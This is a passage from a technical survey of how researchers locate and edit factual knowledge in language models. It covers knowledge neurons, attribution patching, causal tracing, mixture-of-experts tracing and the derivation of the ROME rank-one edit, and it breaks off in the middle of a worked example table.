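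The study used a thousand pairs of sentences that differ in whether a word such as "those" agrees with its noun, as in "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical version with "that". In BERT, the search identified two neurons. It selected one for 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and the other for every pairing with "these" or "those". It selected neither for words of the opposite number. These neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and by several measures the search localized grammar about as sharply as facts.

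Setting the plural neuron to zero also made words like "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used these words. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which tends to come before plural nouns but isn't grammatically plural (one can write "scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

Editing the neurons rarely changed the model's choices. In the most affected set of sentences, the share of correct choices fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, they cite tests by other researchers in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that MLPs store complex "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model.

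The grammar result is a good reason not to treat a short list of influential neurons as evidence of a stored fact. The low success rates are harder to interpret. They show that the neurons alone aren't enough to control the answer. We would expect that if the model had nothing stored there, but also if it stored the same information in several places. The dispute over the word "knowledge" is partly about definitions, because Niu and colleagues require more than ranking the right word first. But an experiment can settle whether the model uses the same neurons each time it recalls a fact.

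### Different wordings, different neurons

The original method can't answer that question well, because it throws away the neurons on which the wordings disagree. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues measured the disagreement instead. For each fact they found the neurons separately for every wording and computed

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two wordings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

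This measure is lenient because a neuron counts as consistent even if it appears for only two of eight wordings. They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold, and repeated the analysis with three methods of finding the neurons. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B.

The exact percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores themselves are low. In LLaMA3-8B, even the facts classed as consistent had average scores between 0.16 and 0.19, and the inconsistent ones averaged 0.03. The paper reports a highly significant difference between the two groups, but that adds little because the same score was used to separate them.

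They then tried to erase facts by setting the corresponding weights to zero. The following results are for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B. In the first three columns of numbers, scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

| Neurons edited | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
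| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high and consistent scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Editing the neurons found for one wording hardly affected other wordings. Editing all the neurons found for any wording did affect them, but it also doubled the model's perplexity and changed many unrelated answers. For facts in the consistent group, single-wording edits carried over to other wordings much better, scoring 0.30.

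Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons are specific to the query, meaning a particular way of asking for the fact, and that attention selects which of them the model uses. They call this query localization. To test the role of attention, they suppressed the positions and heads with the highest attention scores for a query. The activations of that query's neurons and the probability of the answer both fell, while the activations of neurons for other wordings and of randomly chosen neurons changed little.

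Their method in the last row of the table follows from this idea. It ranks each neuron by its average score across wordings and subtracts a penalty for variation:

$$\text{score} = \beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation, and the researchers choose the two weights $\beta$. This gave a much better balance than the other two edits, but it still succeeded on only about a third of the original queries.

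The paper also responds briefly to earlier critics, including Niu and colleagues. It agrees that the thesis oversimplifies, but objects that these critics either did not explore the causes or abandoned neurons altogether. Query localization still studies neurons but does not assume that each fact has a fixed set of them.

Consistency may also be low because a fact depends on hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little. Small differences in wording could then change which neurons score highest, so a search that keeps only the top scorers would return a different list each time, even though the underlying set stays much the same. This would fit Shone and Dunlap's evidence that facts are spread over many neurons. The agreement between the three search methods doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because all three build on integrated gradients. Under either explanation, a list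 of neurons from a single prompt is a poor basis for editing a fact.

### Neurons for private data

Names and phone numbers usually consist of several tokens, whereas the original knowledge neuron score covers an answer of one token. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, extended the score to whole sequences. They multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a private sequence $Y$, given its context $X$, to get the probability $P(Y \mid X)$ that the model reveals all of it. A neuron $w$ with activation $\beta$ then gets the score

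$$\mathrm{Att}(w) = \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\big(Y \mid X,\; w = \tfrac{j}{m}\beta\big)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20$$

The derivative of a product has one term for each factor, so a neuron's score includes its contribution to each part of the name or number. When there are many private sequences, the method counts how often each neuron is among the highest-scoring for a sequence. It then sets the activations of the neurons with the highest counts to zero, without further training.

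Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on the Enron emails, which became public during a legal investigation of the company, and selected 20 phone numbers that the model had memorized. They measured the risk by exposure,

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where $R$ is the set of all possible numbers and the rank is the real number's place when the model orders them by likelihood. A fall of one point means that the number has moved twice as far down the list. Switching off 200 neurons reduced the average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, and perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

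The drop of about six points puts a typical number about 60 times further down the list. But the edited model still ranked the real numbers nearly 300 times higher than a BERT model that had never seen the emails, which had an exposure of 1.58. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence, resulted in an exposure of 3.12 but increased perplexity to 5.43.

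The effect was small for names. The risk measure fell from 1.21 to 1.15, compared with 0.87 for a model not trained on the emails. The paper's formula limits this measure to at most 1, so the scale of these figures is unclear. On 100 randomly chosen sentences, perplexity rose from 2.30 to 3.67, compared with 10.05 for the model not trained on the emails. These results suggest that the neurons store part of the memorized information and that much of the rest is elsewhere.

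The location also changed as the model memorized the emails. The share of selected neurons near the top of the network grew from about 40% after one pass through the data to 80% after six, then hardly changed. Anyone using such scores during training would need to recompute them.

### Weighing one weight against two losses

Both methods identify neurons based only on whether they support the knowledge to be removed, but a neuron or weight may also support knowledge that should stay. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each weight using two datasets, the forget set and the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has unlearned the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it still performs well on the retain set.

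To see how much a weight matters, they multiply it by a factor close to 1. Let $\theta$ be the vector of all weights, $\epsilon$ the vector of factors, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. They want to know

$$\ell_f\big(\epsilon \odot \theta^*(\epsilon)\big) - \ell_f\big(\theta^*(1)\big), \qquad \text{where } \theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_r(\epsilon \odot \theta)$$

This is a two-level optimization problem. The upper level measures how the factors change the forget loss, and the lower level adjusts the weights to keep the retain loss as low as possible.

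For small changes, the answer is again a gradient times a change. By the product rule, increasing the factor on weight $i$ alters the product $\epsilon_i\theta^*_i$ in two ways. The factor itself changes, which contributes $\theta_i$, and the weight adjusts in response, which contributes $d\theta^*_i/d\epsilon_i$. This second part is the implicit gradient. It has to be implicit because there is no formula for $\theta^*$, only the condition that the retain loss has zero slope there. Since the condition holds for every choice of factors, we can differentiate it:

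$$C + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}C$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the retain loss with respect to the weights, and $C$ contains the mixed derivatives with respect to weights and factors. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Jia and colleagues therefore replace it with a single number $\gamma$ on the diagonal, and keep only the part of $C$ that consists of first derivatives. With $g^f_i$ and $g^r_i$ for the slopes of the forget and retain losses at weight $i$, this leaves

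$$S_i \propto \Big(\theta_i - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,g^r_i\Big)\, g^f_i$$

Without the retain term, this would be the ordinary first-order score for removing a weight, which researchers already used for pruning. The bracket is the value the weight would have after one step of gradient descent on the retain loss, with step size $1/\gamma$.

However, the derivation is weaker than it looks. Halving a weight exactly cancels a doubling of its factor. So if the retain loss has a single minimum, solving the lower-level problem exactly would undo any change in the factors (as long as none is zero), and the forget loss wouldn't change. The score is nonzero only because the approximation leaves out the part of $C$ that would cancel $\theta_i$. It makes more sense to treat the formula as a plausible heuristic and judge it by its results.

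The choice of $\gamma$ also matters greatly. Jia and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ for two of their four tasks, which multiplies the retain gradient by a million. For the other two they used $10^4$ and $10^6$, which makes the retain term tiny and the resulting score close to the pruning score. They explain that small values suit retain sets that resemble the model's training data.

After ranking the weights by the absolute value of $S_i$, they run an existing unlearning method on the top-ranked weights and freeze the rest with a mask. In one test, they tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B-beta. With negative preference optimization, which trains a model to disfavour the answers in the forget set, the mask slightly raised the share of wrong answers on the hazardous questions, from 68.7% to 70.3%. It also raised accuracy on a general knowledge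 test from 37.5% to 50.3%, compared with 58.2% before unlearning. In a second test, on facts about fictional authors, the mask again made little difference to forgetting but raised the average score on other knowledge from 0.56 to 0.62, while a random mask lowered it to 0.42.

So the scores seem to identify weights worth protecting, but they don't narrowly locate the unwanted knowledge, since the method typically works best when it selects between 80% and 95% of all weights. Selected weights were more common in the MLPs and in the value and output matrices of attention than in the query and key matrices. The method computes its mask only once, before unlearning starts. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues found that the circuits behind a task shift during fine-tuning, much more in attention than in MLPs. They didn't test gradient scores, but similar drift could make the mask outdated.

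### Gradients as a shortcut for patching

The baselines so far have been zero or a slightly rescaled activation. Activation patching makes a more informative comparison by replacing an activation with its value on a matched prompt, but it needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test.

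Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these effects at once. It runs the model on both prompts, computes the gradient on the clean one, and applies the first-order formula to each component $n$:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n_{\text{clean}}}$$

$L$ can be any score of the output. The same estimate applied to connections instead of components is called edge attribution patching. For several prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each pair's estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

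Researchers use the estimates to decide which components to test first. They start with the highest-ranked ones and measure their real effects by activation patching, which exposes any that the estimate overrated. Components wrongly ranked near the bottom are a more serious problem, because researchers may never test them. Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons for such misses and corrected both in a version of attribution patching called AtP\*.

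The first is saturated attention, a realistic case of the flat part of $\min(a, 1)$. A head compares a query vector with the key vectors and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a key has a score of 6 on this curve, which gives it a weight of 0.998, and the other prompt would reduce the score to −2 and the weight to 0.119. The real change in weight is −0.88, but the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate for a score change of −8 is −0.02.

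AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly, using the query or key from the other prompt, and applies the gradient only from that point on:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(\mathrm{attn}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{attn}_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \mathrm{attn}}$$

This adds less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. For a key, the correction sums the changes over every query that reads it.

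The second reason is that a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To deal with this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then combines the absolute values:

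$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\big|$$

If the indirect effect in the example runs through a single layer, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of +1.00, so the component now appears in the ranking. Dividing by $L-1$ instead of $L$ compensates for the pass that blocks the component's own layer, which removes its direct effect.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing its estimated rankings with those from exhaustive activation patching. In one factual test, the clean prompt asked for Barcelona's country and the other prompt asked for Beijing's. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the alternatives, which included patching random groups of components. AtP\* was even better at avoiding large misses. Plain attribution patching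 worked only slightly less well on two unrelated passages of text, so it doesn't seem to need a carefully matched pair.

The right correction depends on the data. Cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of it. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, only the attention correction for attention components over many pairs, and plain AtP for neurons over many pairs. They are less confident about using gradients for whole layers, where the change is larger and a linear estimate may be less accurate. To check for important components that were still missed, they describe patching random subsets of the low-ranked components and using the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect that any one of them could have.

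The check covers errors in the estimate, not the limits of noising itself, such as its tendency to miss components that have a backup.

### Better gradients, and repeated ones

More recent work changes the gradient itself, because raw gradients in deep networks can vary erratically with small changes in the input. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) use a modified gradient based on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit for an output backwards through the network by fixed rules. They cite a 2025 study by Jafari and colleagues, which found that such gradients predict the effects of patching in language models better than raw ones.

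One rule replaces the local slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For $\min(a, 1)$ at $a = 2$, that ratio is one half, and multiplying it by the change in $a$ from 0 to 2 gives the correct output change of 1 without an integral. Another rule applies where the model multiplies two activations, as in a gated MLP. Ordinary gradient-times-activation scoring assigns the whole product to each factor, so this rule halves both scores.

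Even the improved gradient mispredicted the effects of some neurons. Ernst and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama 3.2 (3B) that would make it translate English words into French without any examples in the prompt. They tested a random selection of the 16 neurons with the largest predicted benefit, and some lowered the score of the correct translation instead of raising it. The effects also changed unevenly with the strength of the intervention, and the best strength for one neuron depended on what they did to another.

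To solve this, they use the first ranking only as a starting point. They apply the intervention, recompute the gradients with it in place, adjust which neurons to change and by how much, and repeat for up to 50 steps. Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 1 to 64 neurons was usually enough to make the model perform the task, and the results often matched those from a prompt with ten worked examples.

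One type of task was naming the capital of a given country, but the neurons in this study were outputs of attention heads at the last token, and the goal was to make the model carry out a task. The study doesn't test whether the same procedure would find the neurons responsible for recalling a single capital. Still, it gives a reason to be cautious about methods that score neurons individually, rank them once, and then edit the top few together, as Knowledge Neurons and DEPN do.

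## Changing activations and measuring the effect

Causal tracing is the best-known intervention method for locating factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues used it to argue that GPT models recall facts through MLPs in their middle layers.

### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves the residual stream at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of "Space", "Need" and "le", which removes much of the information about which building the prompt mentions. The third run uses the same noisy embeddings, but the researcher replaces a single state, such as the one at "le" after layer 15, with its value from the clean run and lets the rest of the computation continue normally.

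Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ its probability when the researcher restores the state $h$. The total effect measures how much damage the noise does, and the indirect effect measures how much of it one state repairs:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

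The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | Total effect: 0.50 |
| State at "le" restored, layer 15 | 0.35 | Indirect effect: 0.25 |
| State at "Space" restored, layer 15 | 0.12 | Indirect effect: 0.02 |
| State at "of" restored, last layer | 0.60 | Indirect effect: 0.50 |

In this example, restoring the state at "le" undoes half the damage. The last row would equal the total effect for any fact, because the model computes its prediction directly from that state. The indirect effects don't add up to the total, because the stream at layer 15 still contains most of what was there at layer 14, and the effects of both states include this shared information.

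### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, using ten random draws of noise for each prompt. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. States with large indirect effects appeared in two places. One was the final token of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the prediction comes from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the total effect. (A figure in the paper's appendix implies a smaller gain of 6.5 points.)

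Restoring only MLP outputs or only attention outputs separates their effects. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by up to 1.6. At the final token, attention had the larger effect, peaking at about 8 points around layer 32. These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect.

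The researchers also tested whether the MLPs at the last subject token were necessary. They restored a state at that token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so they help only through later MLPs' processing. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because they already included the MLPs' contribution. Freezing the attention outputs made no comparable difference.

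Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add memorized properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the final token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

Some facts don't follow the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word. The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on the word "Madame", so the model may have guessed a French location from the title. Keeping only facts that the model gets right doesn't remove such lucky guesses. A researcher who wants to correct a particular fact needs to trace that fact instead of relying on the average.

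### Blocking attention, and three steps of recall

Causal tracing identifies states that can bring the answer back, but doesn't show when the information travels from the subject to the final token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this with a method they call attention knockout. Attention heads already use a mask to stop each token from reading the tokens after it. Attention knockout extends the mask. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ in layer $\ell$, it sets

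$$M^{\ell}_{rc} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head}$$

before the head converts its scores into weights. The weight on $c$ becomes zero, and the other weights increase so that they still add up to 1.

Blocking a single layer may have little effect, since the information could have passed in an earlier one. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, on about 1,200 facts per model. When the final token couldn't attend to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. The final token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject afterwards. This order also held for prompts that mentioned the relation before the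 subject.

From these results and several further tests, they describe recall in three steps:

1. **Enriching the subject.** Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the stream at its last token. For the Space Needle, these might include its city, its height and its architect.
2. **Passing on the relation.** The words "is in the city of" send information to the final token about what kind of attribute the prompt asks for.
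3. **Extracting the attribute.** Attention heads at the final token read the enriched subject and pick out "Seattle".

To measure enrichment, the researchers applied vocabulary projection to the stream at the last subject token, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. However, the measure counts related words rather than correct facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

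To measure extraction, they identified the token each attention block promoted most strongly at the final position. In GPT-2 XL, this token matched the model's eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of facts, but for only 30.2% when the final position could not attend to the subject. The corresponding figure for MLPs at the final position was 31.3%. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when the subject's state was projected onto the vocabulary, so attention doesn't just copy the top-ranked token from that state.

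Attention may also store part of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head mapped a subject token to the answer. These mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. This complicates the account by Meng and colleagues, in which MLPs store the facts and attention copies them. But the evidence is indirect, because the analysis applied the heads' weights to plain token embeddings, while in a real run the heads receive enriched states.

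### When noise and wide windows mislead

Meng and colleagues got the same pattern with uniform noise and with noise that matched the distribution of real embeddings, but these checks can't reveal a problem common to all noise. The much weaker peak with matched subjects suggested such a problem, and Zhang and Nanda found further evidence in GPT-2 small. One head in the model's first layer helps it complete sentences about John and Mary by detecting the repeated name. With noise, the head appeared to harm performance. It reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely broke down. If a component known to help appears harmful, the corruption may have disrupted the mechanism under study. Zhang and Nanda recommend noise only when no suitable subject with the same number of tokens is available.

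Restoring many layers at once causes a different problem. The ten-layer window that gives the MLP peak "at layer 17" covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why a window may have a larger effect than its layers have separately. The layers may perform one computation together, in which case the extra effect is real. Or the window may keep corrupted information from entering between the restored layers, which would inflate the result. They advise testing single layers first and using windows only when the separate effects are small. Meng and colleagues found small single-layer effects, so their use of windows was reasonable.

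### Later layers compensate

Removing a component can also change what the rest of the model does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual prompts. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the score fell. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. We would expect it to fall by at least that much, because the replacement could also disrupt later layers.

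To find out why, they measured every layer's direct contribution again after the replacement. In one example, when they removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't have caused the compensation.

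Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the score of "Seattle". When a researcher removes it, a later attention layer adds 1.0 more than before and the late MLPs subtract 0.6 less, so the score falls by only 0.4. A researcher who looks only at this drop would underestimate the layer's contribution by a factor of five. Measuring the direct contributions again after the removal shows which layers compensate, and the researcher can then remove them together with the original one.

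In many newer models, layers counteract one another even when the model is intact. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 often add vectors to the stream that point in partly opposite directions, with cosine similarities typically between −0.3 and −0.15, so each layer undoes part of what the previous one wrote. When the researchers varied the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction varied roughly in proportion. Weakening a layer in such a model therefore also weakens the correction that follows, and the change in output may understate how much the layer wrote.

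GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern. Much of the evidence on causal tracing comes from GPT-2 XL, so that evidence can't be used to judge how strongly this kind of correction affects tracing in newer models.

### Effects that single tests miss

Removing components one at a time can miss redundant ones, as in the OR gate. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that backups are easier to find if they become active only when the main component fails. Researchers can remove the known components and see which others start to matter. If both components are active all the time, researchers have no obvious place to start and may have to test sets of components. The compute needed grows quickly with the size of the sets. Even GPT-2 small, with only 144 attention heads, has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

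A less expensive warning sign comes from Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They compare the effect of removing a component from a clean run with the effect of restoring it in a corrupted one. With $Y$ for the output score, the difference is the component's interaction with the rest of the model:

$$\mathrm{INT} = (Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{removed}}) - (Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}})$$

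If the component contributes the same amount whatever the other components do, INT is zero.

In GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary, restoring one of the heads that copy the right name raised the score by 2.575, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.294, which gives an interaction of −2.281. This head ranked first by restoration and twelfth by removal. Four backup heads fell further, from ranks 4 to 12 by restoration to ranks 15 to 128 by removal. But nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by removal, and only one of them did by restoration, because they depend on other heads that the corruption had also disrupted.

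Interactions between groups can be just as large. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the score by about 4.8, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed. A fixed importance score for these heads would be misleading because the sign of their effect depends on the rest of the model.

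A large interaction shows that a component needs to be tested together with others, but it doesn't identify which ones. Three of the four backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were present. Another head had a small interaction of its own, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were absent. Vaidvanathan and colleagues see the measurement as a way to narrow the search over groups of components, not to replace it.

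Interactions are smaller when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar. The study did not test factual recall, but its mathematical analysis shows that interactions can grow with the distance between clean and corrupted activations, so they may be considerable under the heavy noise used in causal tracing.

### Has the early site held up in newer models?

Meng and colleagues found the same early site in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although attention in the first layers mattered more there than in GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, testing each on 100 facts it recalled correctly. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs at the last subject token again had the largest effects. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek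 models built on them, restoring early attention outputs at that token also had a strong effect, sometimes stronger than that of the MLPs.

The freezing test gave a different result. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared in four of the models when the researchers froze the layers where the effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Attention frozen | MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|
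| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLPs dominate in all four. But when Choe and colleagues set attention outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive early layers, the Qwen models produced far fewer words related to the subject. They trust this result more because they think information can bypass a frozen attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention.

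The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which early attention assembles the name and MLPs then look up the facts. To recognize the Space Needle at "le", the model has to gather information from "Space" and "Need". In the freezing test those tokens stay corrupted, so attention brings in noise whether or not the researcher freezes it. Setting attention to zero in an otherwise normal run would keep the model from assembling the name, which would impair recall even if attention stored no facts. The difference between model families is also inconsistent, since blocking early attention impaired recall in LLaMA-3.2-3B too. The role of attention at the early site therefore remains unsettled, but there is good evidence that the model processes the subject there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early MLP site at the last subject token even in language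 models that fill in masked words in any order.

Mixture-of-experts models divide their MLPs into experts, so a single expert might hold a fact. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* by corrupting the subject with noise and then restoring expert outputs at the final token. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice.

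In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, restoring all the expert outputs of layer 44 raised the score of the true answer relative to a false one by 0.901. A single expert accounted for 0.463 of this, far more than the average for the other active experts. Inserting the same expert's output from a different fact had almost no effect, so the expert carried information specific to the original fact. However, restoring this expert's output never made the correct answer the model's top prediction.

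Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts, gave a different result. The chosen expert restored less than the other active experts, but the two active experts together restored more than randomly chosen pairs. When a layer restores the answer, the effect may therefore come from one expert or several. The researchers changed activations only at the final token, so they didn't test whether these models have the early site at the subject.

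*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* compares languages instead of adding noise. It takes questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and looks for experts that the model uses more when it answers correctly. To test these experts, the researchers blocked the model from choosing them, so that it used the next-ranked ones instead. Disabling about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts made more than 40% of the answers wrong. This is a large effect for 0.3% of the experts, but more than half of the answers stayed correct. The method works only for facts that the model recalls inconsistently. Facts that it recalls in every language may be spread over more experts and be even harder to disable.

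## Rewriting a fact with a closed-form edit

After tracing a fact to a layer and a token, a researcher can try to change it there. Meng and colleagues did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which can make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle by altering one weight matrix. ROME treats this matrix, the second in an MLP, as a linear associative memory that maps keys to values. The key for the Space Needle is the neuron activations at "le", the last token of its name, and the value is the MLP's output.

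### Deriving the update

Let $W$ be the matrix, $k_*$ the Space Needle's key, and $v_*$ a value that would make the model answer "Paris". The edited matrix $\hat W$ has to satisfy $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Infinitely many matrices do, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the rest of the memory least. If the columns of $K$ are the keys that the layer already uses, and the columns of $V$ are their values, the problem is

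$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

where the squared norm adds up the squared errors over all keys.

Suppose $W$ is already the best least-squares fit to the old keys and values. Setting the derivative to zero then gives $WC = VK^\top$, with $C = KK^\top$. The constraint adds a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, which turns the condition into $\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and so

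$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

To find $\Lambda$, we insert this into the constraint:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is the correction, the difference between the value we want and the value the layer currently returns. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. It can change every weight in the layer, but each row of the update is a multiple of the same row vector.

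The derivation assumes that $W$ was fit to a list of keys and values. Pretraining doesn't do this, but the formula holds without that assumption. Minimizing $\|(\hat W - W)K\|^2$, the change in the layer's outputs for its existing keys, gives the same update formula for any $W$.

$C$ is the uncentered covariance of the keys, up to a constant factor that cancels between $C^{-1}k_*$ and the denominator of $\Lambda$. It measures how much the layer uses each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 activation vectors, which they collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles and sampling all kinds of tokens, not just names.

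### A worked example

For any other key $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by a share of the correction:

$$\hat W k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, but a key with two entries is enough to show what $C$ does. Let $k_* = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the denominator is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and the output for the key $(1, 0)$ changes by 0.6 times the correction.

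Now suppose the layer already uses the key $(1, 0)$ four times and the key $(0, 1)$ once. Then $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and $C^{-1}k_* = (0.15,\ 0.8)$. The denominator is $0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73$, so the output for $(1, 0)$ moves by only $0.15/0.73 \approx 0.21$ of the correction.

| Key | Share of the correction, $C$ = identity | Share of the correction, $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
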